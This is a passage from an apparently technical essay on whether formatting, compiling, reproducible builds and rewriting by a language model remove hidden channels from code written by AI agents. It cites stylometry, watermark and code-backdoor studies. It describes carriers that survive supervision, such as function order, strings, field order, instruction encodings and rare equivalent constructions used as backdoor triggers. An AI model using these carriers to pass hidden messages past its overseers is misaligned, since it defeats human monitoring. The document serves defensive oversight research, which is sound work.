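The counts so far cover only the carriers that somebody has thought to list, but code stylometry can check a tool's output without such a list. If a classifier can still identify a file's author after a tool has processed it, the tool has left in place some choices that vary from writer to writer.

A test of whether the author can still be recognised is fair only if the classifier is trained on normalized code. Otherwise, it may fail just because the processed files differ from its training data. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019), a classifier that used only layout recognised 27.5% of programmers, but 4.5% after clang-format had processed the test files.

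### Fifty-nine programmers

*Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* describes a test that meets this condition. The researchers used Python programs from Google Code Jam, where everyone solves the same problems, so a classifier could not recognise people by the subjects they wrote about. They kept 59 authors with ten files each, averaging 62 lines per file. They then formatted one copy of the collection with Black, minified another with Python Minifier, and trained a new classifier on each version. They used six files per author for training, two for tuning and two for the final test.

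The classifier used pairs of tokens and the path between them in the concrete syntax tree, which records layout as well as constructs. The researchers left out comments so that the classifier would learn programming style rather than wording. They also trained a classifier on the abstract syntax trees of the original files.

| Version of the code | Accuracy | Information about the author, at least |
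|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.86% | 3.1 bits |
| After Black | 52.68% | 2.1 bits |
| After Python Minifier | 50.00% | 1.95 bits |
| Original, abstract syntax tree only | 51.00% | 2.0 bits |

Guessing would be right 1.69% of the time. The first three percentages match 76 correct answers out of 112 files before formatting, 59 after formatting and 56 after minification. With so few files, each accuracy has a margin of about nine percentage points either way. The drop after formatting is probably real, but the further drop of three files after minification could easily be chance.

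Black hardly changes the abstract syntax tree, so a classifier that sees only the tree should do about as well after formatting as before. The classifier for formatted code did about as well as the one that saw only the tree, which suggests that Black removed most of the clues that layout gave about the author. *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022) explains that the remaining clues are harder to remove because names and other lexical features are tied to the program's syntax and meaning, so no tool can unify them as easily as spacing.

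The minifier's poor showing needs a qualification. The researchers had already discarded the comments, so the minifier got no credit for deleting them.

### From accuracy to bits

The last column of the table comes from *Fano's inequality*, which converts a classifier's error rate into a minimum amount of information. Let *M* be the number of possible authors and *e* the share of files the classifier gets wrong. If all authors are equally likely, a file holds at least

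log₂(*M*) − *H*(*e*) − *e* · log₂(*M* − 1)

bits about its author, where *H*(*e*) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities *e* and 1 − *e*. This is Roger and Greenblatt's estimate of capacity with authors in place of messages. Identifying one of 59 people takes 5.88 bits, so the result for the original files is 5.88 − 0.91 − 1.88, or about 3.1 bits.

The result is a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more information. This one used a random sample of 200 paths per file, about 3% of the total. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* cites an earlier neural network that identified the author of 88.86% of files by 70 authors from the same contest, using only abstract syntax trees. By Fano's inequality, those trees held at least 4.9 bits about the author, and a formatter would have removed almost none of that information. The comparison is rough because the two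 experiments used different data preparation and testing methods.

In the experiment, all authors are equally likely, as assumed, because each contributed the same number of files. In a repository where one agent writes nearly everything, a reader can be almost certain who wrote a file before opening it, so the file can reveal far less about its author.

Accuracy also depends on where the code comes from. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) reviewed 47 studies and found that most picked the author from a fixed list and relied on a few standard datasets. Results on contest code may overstate how well the method works on other code. In one study of C++ programmers, accuracy was 95% for 100 contest programmers but 60% for 100 programmers from real GitHub projects.

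### Normalizing code to defeat a disguise

Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, used normalization to keep authors recognisable. They were defending against software that applies semantics-preserving transformations to a program until a classifier attributes it to the wrong person. Their method, Normalize-and-Predict, converts code to a standard form both before training the classifier and before classifying a new file. This should remove any disguise that uses only the normalizer's own transformations.

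The normalizer covered 35 of the disguising software's 42 transformations. It turns `for` loops into `while` loops, splits compound conditions, replaces C-style input and output with the C++ equivalents, and deletes unused functions. Each rule lowers a count, such as the number of `for` loops, so the process always ends. The output only has to feed a classifier, and it would not be a safe replacement for the original, because rules such as changing every integer type to the widest one can alter what a program computes.

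Wang and colleagues tested the method on 1,632 C++ files by 204 contestants who solved the same eight problems. They trained the classifiers on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each problem had been used as the test.

| Test files | Random forest | Random forest, normalized | Neural network | Neural network, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 90.4% | 76.1% | 88.4% | 78.7% |
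| Disguised with the 35 covered transformations | 13.2% | 72.3% | 21.1% | 73.7% |
| Disguised with all 42 | 0.8% | 70.2% | 0.9% | 71.5% |
| Disguised with the 7 uncovered ones | 10.2% | 37.3% | 21.1% | 49.9% |

For someone who wants to remove information, the results for undisguised files matter most. Wang and colleagues treat the loss of accuracy on these files as a drawback of making attribution robust, but it also measures how much identifying style the normalizer erased. By Fano's inequality, the random forest's accuracy implies that the files carried at least 6.5 bits of information about the author before normalization and 5.0 bits afterwards, out of a possible 7.7. A normalizer with rules for loops, conditions, declarations and library calls therefore left most of the measurable identifying style in place. Some of it probably remained because the normalizer did not rename anything.

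Accuracy on files disguised with transformations the normalizer covers was lower than on undisguised files, by 3.8 points for the random forest and 5.0 points for the neural network. A perfect normalizer would leave no gap, because it would give a file and its disguised version the same form. Finding that exact form could require searching every equivalent version of a program, and the number of versions can grow exponentially with the number of transformations. The normalizer instead applies whichever rule fits until none does, which sometimes gives different results for equivalent programs. A tool can therefore remove less than its list of rules suggests.

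The normalizer's biggest weakness was the seven transformations it did not cover. These included renaming variables and functions, and moving a function's code into the place that calls it. Wang and colleagues left out the latter because it can break other files in a large project. When the disguising software applied only these seven to normalized code, the classifiers named the wrong author at least half the time. A writer could hide a message by varying the same features, and this normalizer would leave it intact.

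Normalization still worked better than training the neural network on disguised examples. That training reached only 25.1% accuracy when the software used all 42 transformations, and it required more than 20 days of extra processing, compared with under 12 hours for normalization.

### Recognising models from their code

Classifiers can tell which language model wrote a program, even though the models learn from much of the same public code. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, collected 32,000 C programs from eight models. Their best classifier chose the right model out of five 95.40% of the time, and distinguished the closely related GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 97.56% of the time. They also trained another classifier, BERT, with and without the comments in the code. Removing the comments lowered its accuracy on the five models from 92.65% to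 85.45%.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, compared four models in four programming languages and tested their classifier on 228 problems it had not seen. The classifier was right 98.38% of the time for programs with comments and 92.72% for programs without. Accuracy dropped most for Python, from 98.24% to 85.28%. The programs without comments were produced mainly by telling the models not to write any, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a tool that deletes comments.

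The English in a model's comments also evidently stays much the same across programming languages. A classifier trained on C, Go and Java identified which model wrote a Python program 93.48% of the time when the program had comments, but only 69.70% when it did not.

Removing names as well as comments had little effect in JavaScript. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, gathered 50,000 server programs from 20 models and ran them through Terser to shorten the names in them. One classifier's accuracy fell from 85.95% to 83.61%. Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that classifiers rely on a program's structure and how data moves through it, which would fit earlier evidence that some programmers remain recognisable from compiled code.

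Their experiment does not settle that. Terser also keeps strings and, by default, attribute names, and server programs tend to contain many error messages and log entries. A classifier that reads the text could have learned how each model phrases them. The 20 models answered the same 250 tasks ten times each, so the classifier may also have been trained on other answers to a test task. In a separate check on original code from five models, accuracy dropped by only one or two points on entirely new tasks, but there was no such check on code with shortened names.

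Barkhordar and Thapa report a much larger effect for their structural normalizer in Python. A simple classifier based on short character sequences correctly identified which of five models had written the code 73.4% of the time before normalization and 40.7% afterwards. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Code and number of models | What was removed | Accuracy | Information about the model, at least |
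|---|---|---|---|
| C, five models | Comments | 92.65% → 85.45% | 1.8 → 1.4 bits |
| Four languages, four models | Comments | 98.38% → 92.72% | 1.9 → 1.5 bits |
| JavaScript, 20 models | Layout, comments and local names | 85.95% → 83.61% | 3.1 → 3.0 bits |
| Python, five models | Layout, comments, docstrings, annotations and local names | 73.4% → 40.7% | 1.0 → 0.2 bits |

The difference between the Python and JavaScript results could come from the code or the classifiers. The Python solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines and solved small exercises, while the JavaScript tasks called for complete services, which leave more room for individual choices. The JavaScript classifier was also a large neural network trained on tens of thousands of examples. Nobody has run both tools and both classifiers on the same code, so the two explanations can't yet be separated.

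Normalization works best on short functions. There, it raised the share of identical pairs of solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 from under 1% to 28%. When two solutions are identical, a reader cannot tell which model wrote which. But a classifier shown one normalized solution by GPT-5 and one by another model still picked out GPT-5's at least 93% of the time. GPT-5's normalized solutions averaged 10.3 lines, against 6.1 to 8.4 for the other four models, and the normalizer has no rule for shortening long solutions.

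Barkhordar and Thapa also asked models to recognise code without training them for the task. Before normalization, GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time. Afterwards it did so 45.2% of the time, no better than guessing, although the trained classifier still told the same two models apart 93.9% of the time. A supervisor who tests a tool by asking a model whether it recognises its own code could therefore wrongly conclude that the fingerprint is gone.

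### Agents leave text around their code

Coding agents usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes with a title, a description and commits that each have their own message. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, analysed 33,580 pull requests from five agents, including OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. A classifier that combined features of the messages, the structure of the request and the code identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Multi-line commit messages were the strongest sign of Codex, while Claude Code stood out partly by its use of conditional statements.

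*AgenTag* (2026) uses pull requests from the same five agents and finds that the code changes add almost nothing to attribution, whichever of four ways the researchers represent them. For human authors, the code is usually the better evidence. Normalizing the agents' code would therefore barely hinder someone trying to identify the agent. The code may still contain fingerprints, since they would add nothing if the messages already identified the agent. Formatters and minifiers don't change commit messages or descriptions, so anything hidden there would also survive.

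### Habits and messages

A fingerprint shows that writers differ. It does not show that any of them can steer the features that give them away, which is what sending a message requires. The distinction has a simple mathematical form. Let *A* be the writer and *X* the normalized program for a given task. The total variation in the programs splits into two parts:

*H*(*X*) = *I*(*A*; *X*) + *H*(*X* | *A*).

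Stylometry measures *I*(*A*; *X*), the differences between writers. To hide a message without departing from habit, a writer has to use *H*(*X* | *A*), the variation among the programs they would ordinarily write.

How recognisable an author is and how much their code ordinarily varies are separate properties, and either can be large while the other is zero. A programmer who solves every problem of a certain kind in the same unusual way is easy to recognise but has no ordinary variation in which to hide anything. Two copies of the same model have the same habits, so no classifier can tell their work apart, yet each may have many natural ways to write a function. A stylometry score at the level of chance therefore doesn't prove that a tool has closed the channel.

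Models can control some identifying features when asked. Guo and colleagues asked for programs without comments and got them. Barkhordar and Thapa found that prompts requesting documentation and descriptive names made the models' styles more alike. But minifiers already remove most of those features. Barkhordar and Thapa warn that a model could also exaggerate its verbosity as a signal, and some of that verbosity would survive their normalizer as extra lines of code.

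Tihanyi and colleagues compared JavaScript programs by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini, which gives a rough idea of how much one model's programs vary. On a scale where 1 means a complete match, the syntax of two programs by the same model typically scored 0.59, compared with 0.43 for programs by different models. The data-flow scores were 0.40 and 0.19. Programs by the same model are therefore more alike, but they still differ considerably in structure that a formatter or minifier mostly preserves. Much of this variation presumably comes from the random sampling that models use to choose each token. A model that could control the variation would have a channel that comparisons between authors cannot detect, but none of these studies asked a model to try.

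## Does compiling the code close the channel?

A compiler can discard much of the structure that formatters and minifiers have to preserve, because nobody needs to read its output. How much it discards depends on the language and the settings.

### The running example in Python

Before running a file, Python translates it into *bytecode*, simple instructions for a virtual machine. The standard compiler does little optimization. For the two versions of `mean_length`, it drops the comment and the quote marks but keeps the imports in their original order. It also stores the names of local variables, which debuggers and error messages use. The two forms of addition become two variants of one instruction. The bytecode therefore keeps the same five differences as the abstract syntax tree.

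Debug data also preserves some of the layout. Bytecode records the source line of each instruction and, since Python 3.11, the columns, so that error messages can show where an error occurred. An extra blank line or a space after a comma shifts these positions, so a reader of the compiled file can still recover four of the five layout differences, all except the choice of quote marks.

### What an optimizing compiler merges

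Compilers for languages such as C go much further. Here is the loop from `mean_length` in C, written in two ways:

```c
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
    total += lengths[i];
return total;
```

```c
int n = 0, j = 0;
while (j < count) {
    n = n + lengths[j];
    j = j + 1;
}
return n;
```

With optimization on, a C compiler normally produces identical machine code for both loops. It first parses the text, which removes the layout, and then converts the program into an intermediate form. In that form, each loop is a test and a jump, and the variables are numbered values whose names no longer matter. A series of steps called *passes* then simplifies this form.

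*Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example of how much these passes can change. A program passes a number *m* to a function with a loop that counts down from 3 to 1. The loop adds twice the counter to *m* when the counter is even and subtracts 1 when it is odd. *Inlining* replaces the function call with the function's body, and *loop unrolling* replaces the loop with three copies of its contents. Constant folding and dead-code removal, which minifiers also use, then evaluate each test in advance and delete the branches that can never run. Three steps remain: subtract 1, add 4, subtract 1. Writing those steps by hand would produce the same instructions, so the choice between them and the loop can no longer carry a message.

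Other equivalent forms stay different. These two declarations describe the same record:

```c
struct stats { int total; int count; };
```

```c
struct stats { int count; int total; };
```

C requires the compiler to store the fields in the order the programmer declared them. Code that reads `count` therefore looks four bytes into the record in the first case and at its start in the second. The compiler can't standardize the field order of a record that separately compiled files share, and the order of eight such fields holds 15.3 bits.

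Research on software testing gives a rough idea of how often compilers turn equivalent programs into identical code. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes small changes to a program to check whether its tests detect them. Some of the changed programs, or mutants, behave exactly like the original. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) looked for these by compiling each mutant and comparing the result with the compiled original. Among mutants that earlier work had shown to be equivalent, about 30% in C and 54% in Java compiled to the same code as the original. If each of these changes had carried one hidden bit, about 70 of every 100 bits in C and 46 in Java would have remained after compiling.

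Compilers probably do better than this on ordinary choices of style. A typical mutant changes `>` to `>=`, which can make no difference, as when the two values are never equal at that point, but the compiler may be unable to prove that. It has less to prove for `total += x` and `total = total + x`, which are equivalent for all integers. The Java figure also depends on whether the code is optimized before the comparison. As *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) explains, Java optimizes code while the program runs, so adding an optimization step before the comparison finds more equivalents.

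### What survives in the binary

A compiled program, or *binary*, keeps anything that the computer or other programs may need:

| What survives | Why the compiler keeps it |
|---|---|
| Text in strings | The program may print it or compare it with other text |
| Constants | They affect the result, although the compiler may combine several into one |
| Exported names | Other programs use them to find functions |
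| Data layout | Separately compiled code expects each field in a fixed place |
| Call structure | The compiler inlines some functions but leaves many calls in place |
| Algorithm | Compilers rarely replace one method of solving a problem with another |

The compiler can also keep source names in the binary. GCC's `-g` option adds debugging data that, according to *SK2Decompile* (2025), links machine code to source lines, variable names and data structures. *Stripping* a binary removes this data and the symbol table, which lists the names of functions and global variables. Stripping doesn't remove strings, some of which describe the source. In C, for example, an active `assert` check stores its line number and the text of the condition it tests.

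*DuCodeMark* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects dataset watermarks, which the owner of a code collection plants to detect models trained on it. Two earlier schemes, CoProtector and CodeMark, used identifier names, unused code and equivalent constructions. Chen and colleagues used data containing these marks to train three models to *decompile* C programs, or turn binaries back into readable source code. A statistical test found neither mark in any of the models. Chen and colleagues therefore put the trigger for their own watermark in string literals, which survive compilation.

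### Recognising authors from binaries

Stylometry can test for carriers that nobody has listed, in compiled code as in source code. In *Who Wrote This Code?* (2011), Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller trained a classifier on library calls, short instruction sequences and the paths a program can take. It identified the right author for 81% of contest programs when there were ten candidates, and for 51% when there were 191. Random guessing would be right 10% and 0.5% of the time.

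The same method did worse on students' coursework, picking the right author from 20 candidates 38% of the time, compared with about 77% for contest programs. It had fewer programs per student to learn from, but the students had also started from partly written code and followed a strict specification. A supervisor who sets a program's structure in advance may similarly leave an agent less room for variation.

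In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) added features from decompiled code. The classifier in their 2018 version identified who wrote contest programs with 96% accuracy among 100 people and 83% among 600. Among 50 GitHub programmers, its accuracy was 65%. They concluded that neither optimization nor stripping effectively made a program anonymous.

When Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar contest programs, accuracy for 100 authors was only 63%. They then tested groups of 20 authors to find out what the classifier had learned. Some of the features it used came from a disassembler, a tool that translates machine code into readable instructions. This disassembler treated the whole file as instructions, including the strings and the symbol table. Of the 33 influential features they traced to it, 29 came from parts of the file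 without code. Six of these came from the names of source files, which could include the author's username.

The table shows what happened when they limited this disassembler to the code itself.

| Compiler setting | Original study, 100 authors | Replication, 20 authors | Replication, disassembler limited to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 96% | 82% | 68% |
| Level 1 | 93% | 81% | 57% |
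| Level 2 | 89% | 79% | 54% |
| Level 3 | 89% | 80% | 54% |
| No optimization, stripped | 72% | 58% | Not tested |

In the replication, optimization seemed to have almost no effect until the researchers made this correction, after which it lowered accuracy by 14 points. By Fano's inequality, the last column implies that the compiled code carries at least 2.1 of a possible 4.3 bits about the author without optimization, and at least 1.4 bits at level 3. These figures still include some information from text, because the study's other tools could read strings and symbols.

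A username in a file name contaminates the data for research on style, but it belongs in a count of hidden information because a reader can find a message there as easily as in the instructions. The large drop after stripping suggests that names held much of the recoverable information. Both studies stripped only unoptimized programs, so neither shows how much would remain after both optimizing and stripping.

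Other studies suggest caution about the highest accuracies. *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution* (Alrabaee, Shirani and colleagues, 2017) tested both earlier methods on new data. The accuracy of Caliskan and colleagues' method fell to about 20% with more than 700 contest programmers, and that of Rosenblum and colleagues' method fell to about 5% with more than 600. Many of the most influential features reflected a program's purpose or compiler-inserted functions rather than the author's habits. *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro, 2021) reviewed 18 attribution systems and found no clear consensus on which features make up an author's style. All 18 systems assumed that the true author was on a known list.

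These experiments tested human programmers, so they do not show how recognisable a language model's code remains after compilation. Like all stylometry, they measure a writer's habits rather than how much hidden information the code could carry.

### Machine code has its own equivalent forms

Compiling also creates new choices, because a processor often has several instructions that do the same thing. Adding 50 to a register (a small storage slot in the processor) gives the same result as subtracting −50. El-Khalil and Keromytis's *Hydan* (2004) describes a tool that hides messages in such choices. The tool also checks side effects, since addition and subtraction can set some of the processor's status flags differently.

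On average, El-Khalil and Keromytis could hide one bit in every 110 bits of machine code. A 210-kilobyte program with 158 kilobytes of code could therefore hold 11,766 bits. But compilers nearly always choose the same encoding. In 592 OpenBSD programs, every instruction that copied one 32-bit register to another used the same encoding, though two were possible. That choice ordinarily has zero entropy, so a single use of the other encoding would stand out.

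If instruction frequencies had to look normal, capacity fell by a factor of 5,099 on OpenBSD, to one bit per 66 kilobytes of code, but by a factor of only 74 on Windows XP, to one bit per 1.24 kilobytes. At these rates, 158 kilobytes of code would hold about 2 bits on OpenBSD and 127 on Windows XP, almost enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The paper's table labels 1/5,099 as the encoding rate, but its column of kilobytes per bit shows that this number multiplies the original rate.

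The order of functions can hold more hidden data. The programs El-Khalil and Keromytis examined had 315 functions on average, and if that many can be arranged freely, their order can hold about 2,165 bits. A message hidden this way is also harder to recognise, because every program has its own function order. That order normally follows the source code and the order in which the build tools combine the compiled files, so the source code's author can use it too.

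Whoever produces the binary, by contrast, chooses between equivalent instructions, so an agent that submits a finished binary has full control over that choice. An early assembler called A86 used the choice to put a signature into its output. Someone who writes ordinary source code has little direct control over it, although C compilers usually let programmers include assembly instructions in their code.

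A supervisor can remove this freedom by discarding the agent's binary and compiling the source again with a trusted compiler. If the compiler and its settings are independent of the hidden message, the new binary can hold no more information about the message than the source does, by the data processing inequality. Recompiling erases anything hidden in the original binary's instructions, but it keeps messages hidden in strings, function order and other source choices that survive compilation.

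### What reproducible builds add

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same output, bit for bit. Many builds are not reproducible, because their output also depends on details such as the current time, the name of the working folder or the order in which the disk lists files. Python's compiled files, for example, record by default when the source was last modified. Developers make a build reproducible by removing these influences or setting them to fixed values, so that the output depends only on declared inputs.

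This lets a second party check someone else's binary. If the first builder has replaced even one addition with an equivalent subtraction, the two files will differ. A supervisor who only wants a clean binary can use their own trusted rebuild and doesn't need the files to match.

A match shows that the binary came from the declared inputs, but those inputs, including the source, can contain hidden information. If the agent also chose the compiler options or the versions of outside packages, those choices can carry information too, and every honest rebuild will reproduce their effects. The compiler is another input, and a compromised one will give everyone who uses it the same compromised binary.

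Requiring an exact match can reject files that differ only in harmless ways, so some tools use looser comparisons. *Levels of Binary Equivalence for the Comparison of Binaries from Alternative Builds* (2024) tested several methods that transform compiled files before comparing them. The methods recognised between 54.5% and 94.1% of equivalent pairs and rejected at least 98.8% of non-equivalent pairs. However, a looser comparison also lets the builder hide some information. If a check accepts 1,024 versions of a file, the builder can encode 10 bits by choosing among them, whereas requiring an exact match with a fixed output leaves no choice.

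### Most readers still see the source

Compiling creates a new file and leaves the source unchanged, so reviewers, other agents and future models will usually still see the names and comments that the compiler discarded. In Python and JavaScript projects, developers often distribute the source code itself to users.

A supervisor could use a compiler to check a tool that changes the source. If a C file compiles to the same machine code before and after normalization, with the same settings and no debugging data, the tool has preserved the program's behaviour. If the machine code differs, the tool may still have preserved the behaviour, because compilers produce different code for many equivalent programs.

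Showing reviewers decompiled code instead of the source would remove more carriers, but it would make their work much harder. Caliskan and colleagues found that a commercial decompiler turned a program compiled from 70 lines of source into about 900 lines on average. The decompiled code would also lack much of the original naming and all of the ordinary comments, which would make real errors harder to find.

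## Does rewriting by a language model remove more?

Compilers discard a lot of variation, but people can't easily review what they produce. A language model can return ordinary source code and still change names, comments, syntax and structure in one pass. Given Version A of `mean_length`, a model might write this:

```python
import math
import re

def mean_length(text):
    words = re.findall(r"\w+", text)
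    return math.ceil(sum(len(word) for word in words) / max(len(words), 1))
```

The rewrite removes the loop and its running total, and with them the choice between `total += len(word)` and `n = n + len(t)`. But a model rewriting Version B might keep the names `tokens` and `t`, since nothing is wrong with them, and the two results would still differ.

A rule-based tool treats a construction the same way every time, and its rules specify what it will change. A rewriting model has no such rules. It may replace a name in one file and keep it in the next, so only experiments can show how much of a hidden channel it removes. It may also break the program.

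### Five models rewrite a watermark

Choi and colleagues ran such an experiment in July 2026. They marked 250 Python files with a 24-bit identifier, protected by 32 check bits. They then told each of five models to refactor the files, keep the behaviour identical and return only code.

| Rewriting model | Files whose identifier survived | Estimated information left, out of 24 bits |
|---|---|---|
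| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | Under 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.4% | Under 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.8% | 7.0 |

The last column shows the capacity calculated from the survival rates with Roger and Greenblatt's formula. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst because it rewrote only part of the code. It often renamed some variables and left others alone, or restructured the loops and conditions but kept the original names. In a third of the files, the remaining marks were enough to reconstruct the identifier.

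The near-zero results show that the watermark's detector stopped working, but the rewritten files may still hold information. The detector works only if most of the 56 code positions are right, so a rewriter could preserve a fair number of the writer's choices and still score 0%. The estimates in the last column would miss this information too. Choi and colleagues also don't report whether the rewritten programs still worked.

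### When must a mark disappear?

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a theorem that has two premises. The first is that the watermark changes only a program's syntax, so the marked program behaves exactly like the original. The second concerns the rewriter *T*, which may return different programs on different runs. The probability of each possible output must depend only on what the input program does, and not on how someone wrote it. Suppose a program carries the message *m*, and *m̂* is what the detector reads after *T* has rewritten it. If both premises hold,

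Pr[*m̂* = *m*] ≈ 1/*N*,

where *N* is the number of possible messages.

In the proof, the marked and unmarked programs behave alike, so the rewriter's outputs follow the same distribution for both. The output therefore can't depend on the message, and the detector can only guess. A guess at a 24-bit identifier is right about six times in 100 million. The same argument would cover a message hidden in the choice of algorithm, since that choice doesn't affect what the program returns either.

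Real rewriters don't satisfy the second premise, because they read the old text and can copy from it. In the experiment, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder each left one identifier intact, and Qwen3-Coder left four. If identifiers had matched only by luck, the chance of even one match in 250 files would have been about 1 in 67,000. The theorem is therefore a barrier only when the rewriter is ideal, although Choi and colleagues describe it as a barrier for every syntactic watermark added after the code is written. A model that worked from a specification and never saw the code would come closer to the ideal, but the specification would have to describe everything that other code depends on.

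### Does a rewriter settle on one form?

A model that reads the old code could still work as a canonicalizing tool if it always ended up at the same version, whichever version it started from. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 improve the readability of 230 Java snippets five times in a row. The model renamed variables, split methods and cut comments in the early rounds, and changed much less in later ones. The pattern was similar when the researchers first replaced the names with meaningless ones or removed the comments, but the specific changes depended on the starting point.

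Peitek and colleagues conclude that models can reliably bring varied code to a consistent style. That is encouraging for a supervisor, but a rewriter removes a hidden choice between two equivalent programs only if it gives both the same output. Stability, meaning that a second run changes nothing, doesn't guarantee this, since a rewriter that just copied its input would also be stable.

Names didn't always settle even in the weaker sense. When the prompt asked specifically for better names, the model sometimes alternated between options from round to round.

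### Triggers made of equivalent code

Research on *backdoor attacks* measures more directly which choices survive rewriting. An attacker plants a feature, called the trigger, in some of a model's training code and pairs it with a wrong answer. The trained model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. The planted code is therefore a hidden channel from the attacker to the model.

Early triggers were additions to the code, such as an odd name or a statement that never runs. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) instead replaced a common construction with a rare equivalent, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop. They then asked ten language models to rewrite code in a standard style, and counted how often this disrupted each kind of trigger.

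| Trigger | Least effective model | Average of ten models | Most effective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that never runs | 93% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Names chosen to mislead the model (AFRAIDOOR) | 92% | 97.4% | 100% |
| A fragment added to a name, such as `_rb` | 78% | 95.1% | 99% |
| Rare equivalent constructions | 48.17% | 63.45% | 76.67% |

Llama 3 70B disrupted the most equivalent-form triggers and Qwen2.5-14B the fewest, according to the paper's table, although Qwen2.5-14B is described in the text as the most effective defence. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, disrupted 71% of these triggers, more than any of the three larger ones.

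These figures are compatible with the near-total loss of Choi and colleagues' identifier, because a 24-bit identifier survives only if many choices survive together, while a trigger depends on just one. On average, the rewriters left the trigger's choice in place more than a third of the time.

As a rough calculation, suppose a writer uses the rare form in half of all files, and the rewriter never adds it to a file that lacks it. Each rewritten file then still carries between 0.13 and 0.33 bits about the writer's choice, depending on the model. Repetition makes the signal more reliable. If the form appears in ten files and the average rewriter treats each independently, the chance that it removes the form from all ten is about 1%.

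A simple rule did better than any of the models when it covered the construction used as the trigger. With one equivalent-form trigger in 5% of the training data, the attack succeeded 89.1% of the time. Converting all the training code to a different form of the same construction cut this to 7.2%. Standardizing an unrelated construction left it at 89.0%.

When Ye and colleagues made the trigger's own form the standard, the attack's success rate rose to 99.2%. They attribute the rise to the trigger spreading through the data. This is puzzling, because a form that every file shares can't distinguish poisoned files from clean ones. In another of their experiments, attacks weakened as the trigger became more common in clean code. Until someone resolves this, a supervisor cleaning training data has reason to choose the common form as the standard.

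Rewriting whole programs may also be unnecessary if a defender can find the trigger. *CodePurify* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers each name and statement in turn and records how much the backdoored model's confidence changes. In the paper's example, covering the planted statement changed it by 0.68, while covering any other statement barely changed it. If one element stands out, a second model replaces it with something harmless and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. But the defender needs access to the model that reacts to the trigger, and someone supervising a coding agent may not know who the hidden message's reader is.

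### Marks trained to survive rewriting

Watermark designers have begun to treat rewriting as the main threat. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to hide four bits in a function's names and syntax, and another to read them back. They trained the system against a language model that tried to destroy the mark by rewriting the code, and that revised its own instructions after each attempt.

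In the final test, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewrote marked Python functions under four different prompts. Only rewrites that passed all functional tests counted. On average, the reader recovered 75.3% of the bits, compared with 50% by guessing. After rewriting by MiMo-V2.5-Pro, it recovered all four bits in 46.4% of cases, compared with 6.25% by guessing. By Fano's inequality, that model's rewrites still carried at least 0.9 of the four bits.

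The special training accounts for little of this. On the same MiMo rewrites, the older scheme RoSeMary kept all four bits in 40.6% of cases and SrcMarker in 36.2%, though neither was trained against a rewriting model. Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design*, had already found that RoSeMary's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.73 when Qwen2.5-Coder refactored the code. That is a large loss, but 0.73 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

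The rewriting prompt made a bigger difference than the marking scheme. A prompt that mainly produced small local changes left the whole message readable in 56.7% of cases when tested against an early version of RoCoMark. A prompt that asked for new names, loops, intermediate variables and return paths reduced this to 30.9%, and the minimum information left fell from 1.3 bits to 0.4. A supervisor should therefore ask for broad changes, because "refactor this code" lets the model leave any part of the code unchanged.

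Zhang and colleagues give an example of a watermark surviving in a function that adds up certain elements of a list. RoCoMark changed the function's `for` loop to a `while` loop, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash then renamed the variables but kept the `while` loop. The reader recovered all four bits, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the preserved loop. But DeepSeek also turned the `for` loops in the SrcMarker and RoSeMary versions into `while` loops, so a `while` loop in its output is weak evidence of which loop it received. The reader may have used other traces, or it may have recovered the bits by chance, since random guesses at four bits are all correct one time in 16.

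### A reader who has the original

*CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It assigns each of four bits to a class of changes: names, loops, arithmetic and the organization of the code. A language model makes a change from a class if its bit is 1 and makes none if it is 0. To recover the bits, the reader looks up the closest match to a suspicious file in a store of original programs, then uses a model to identify which classes of change were made.

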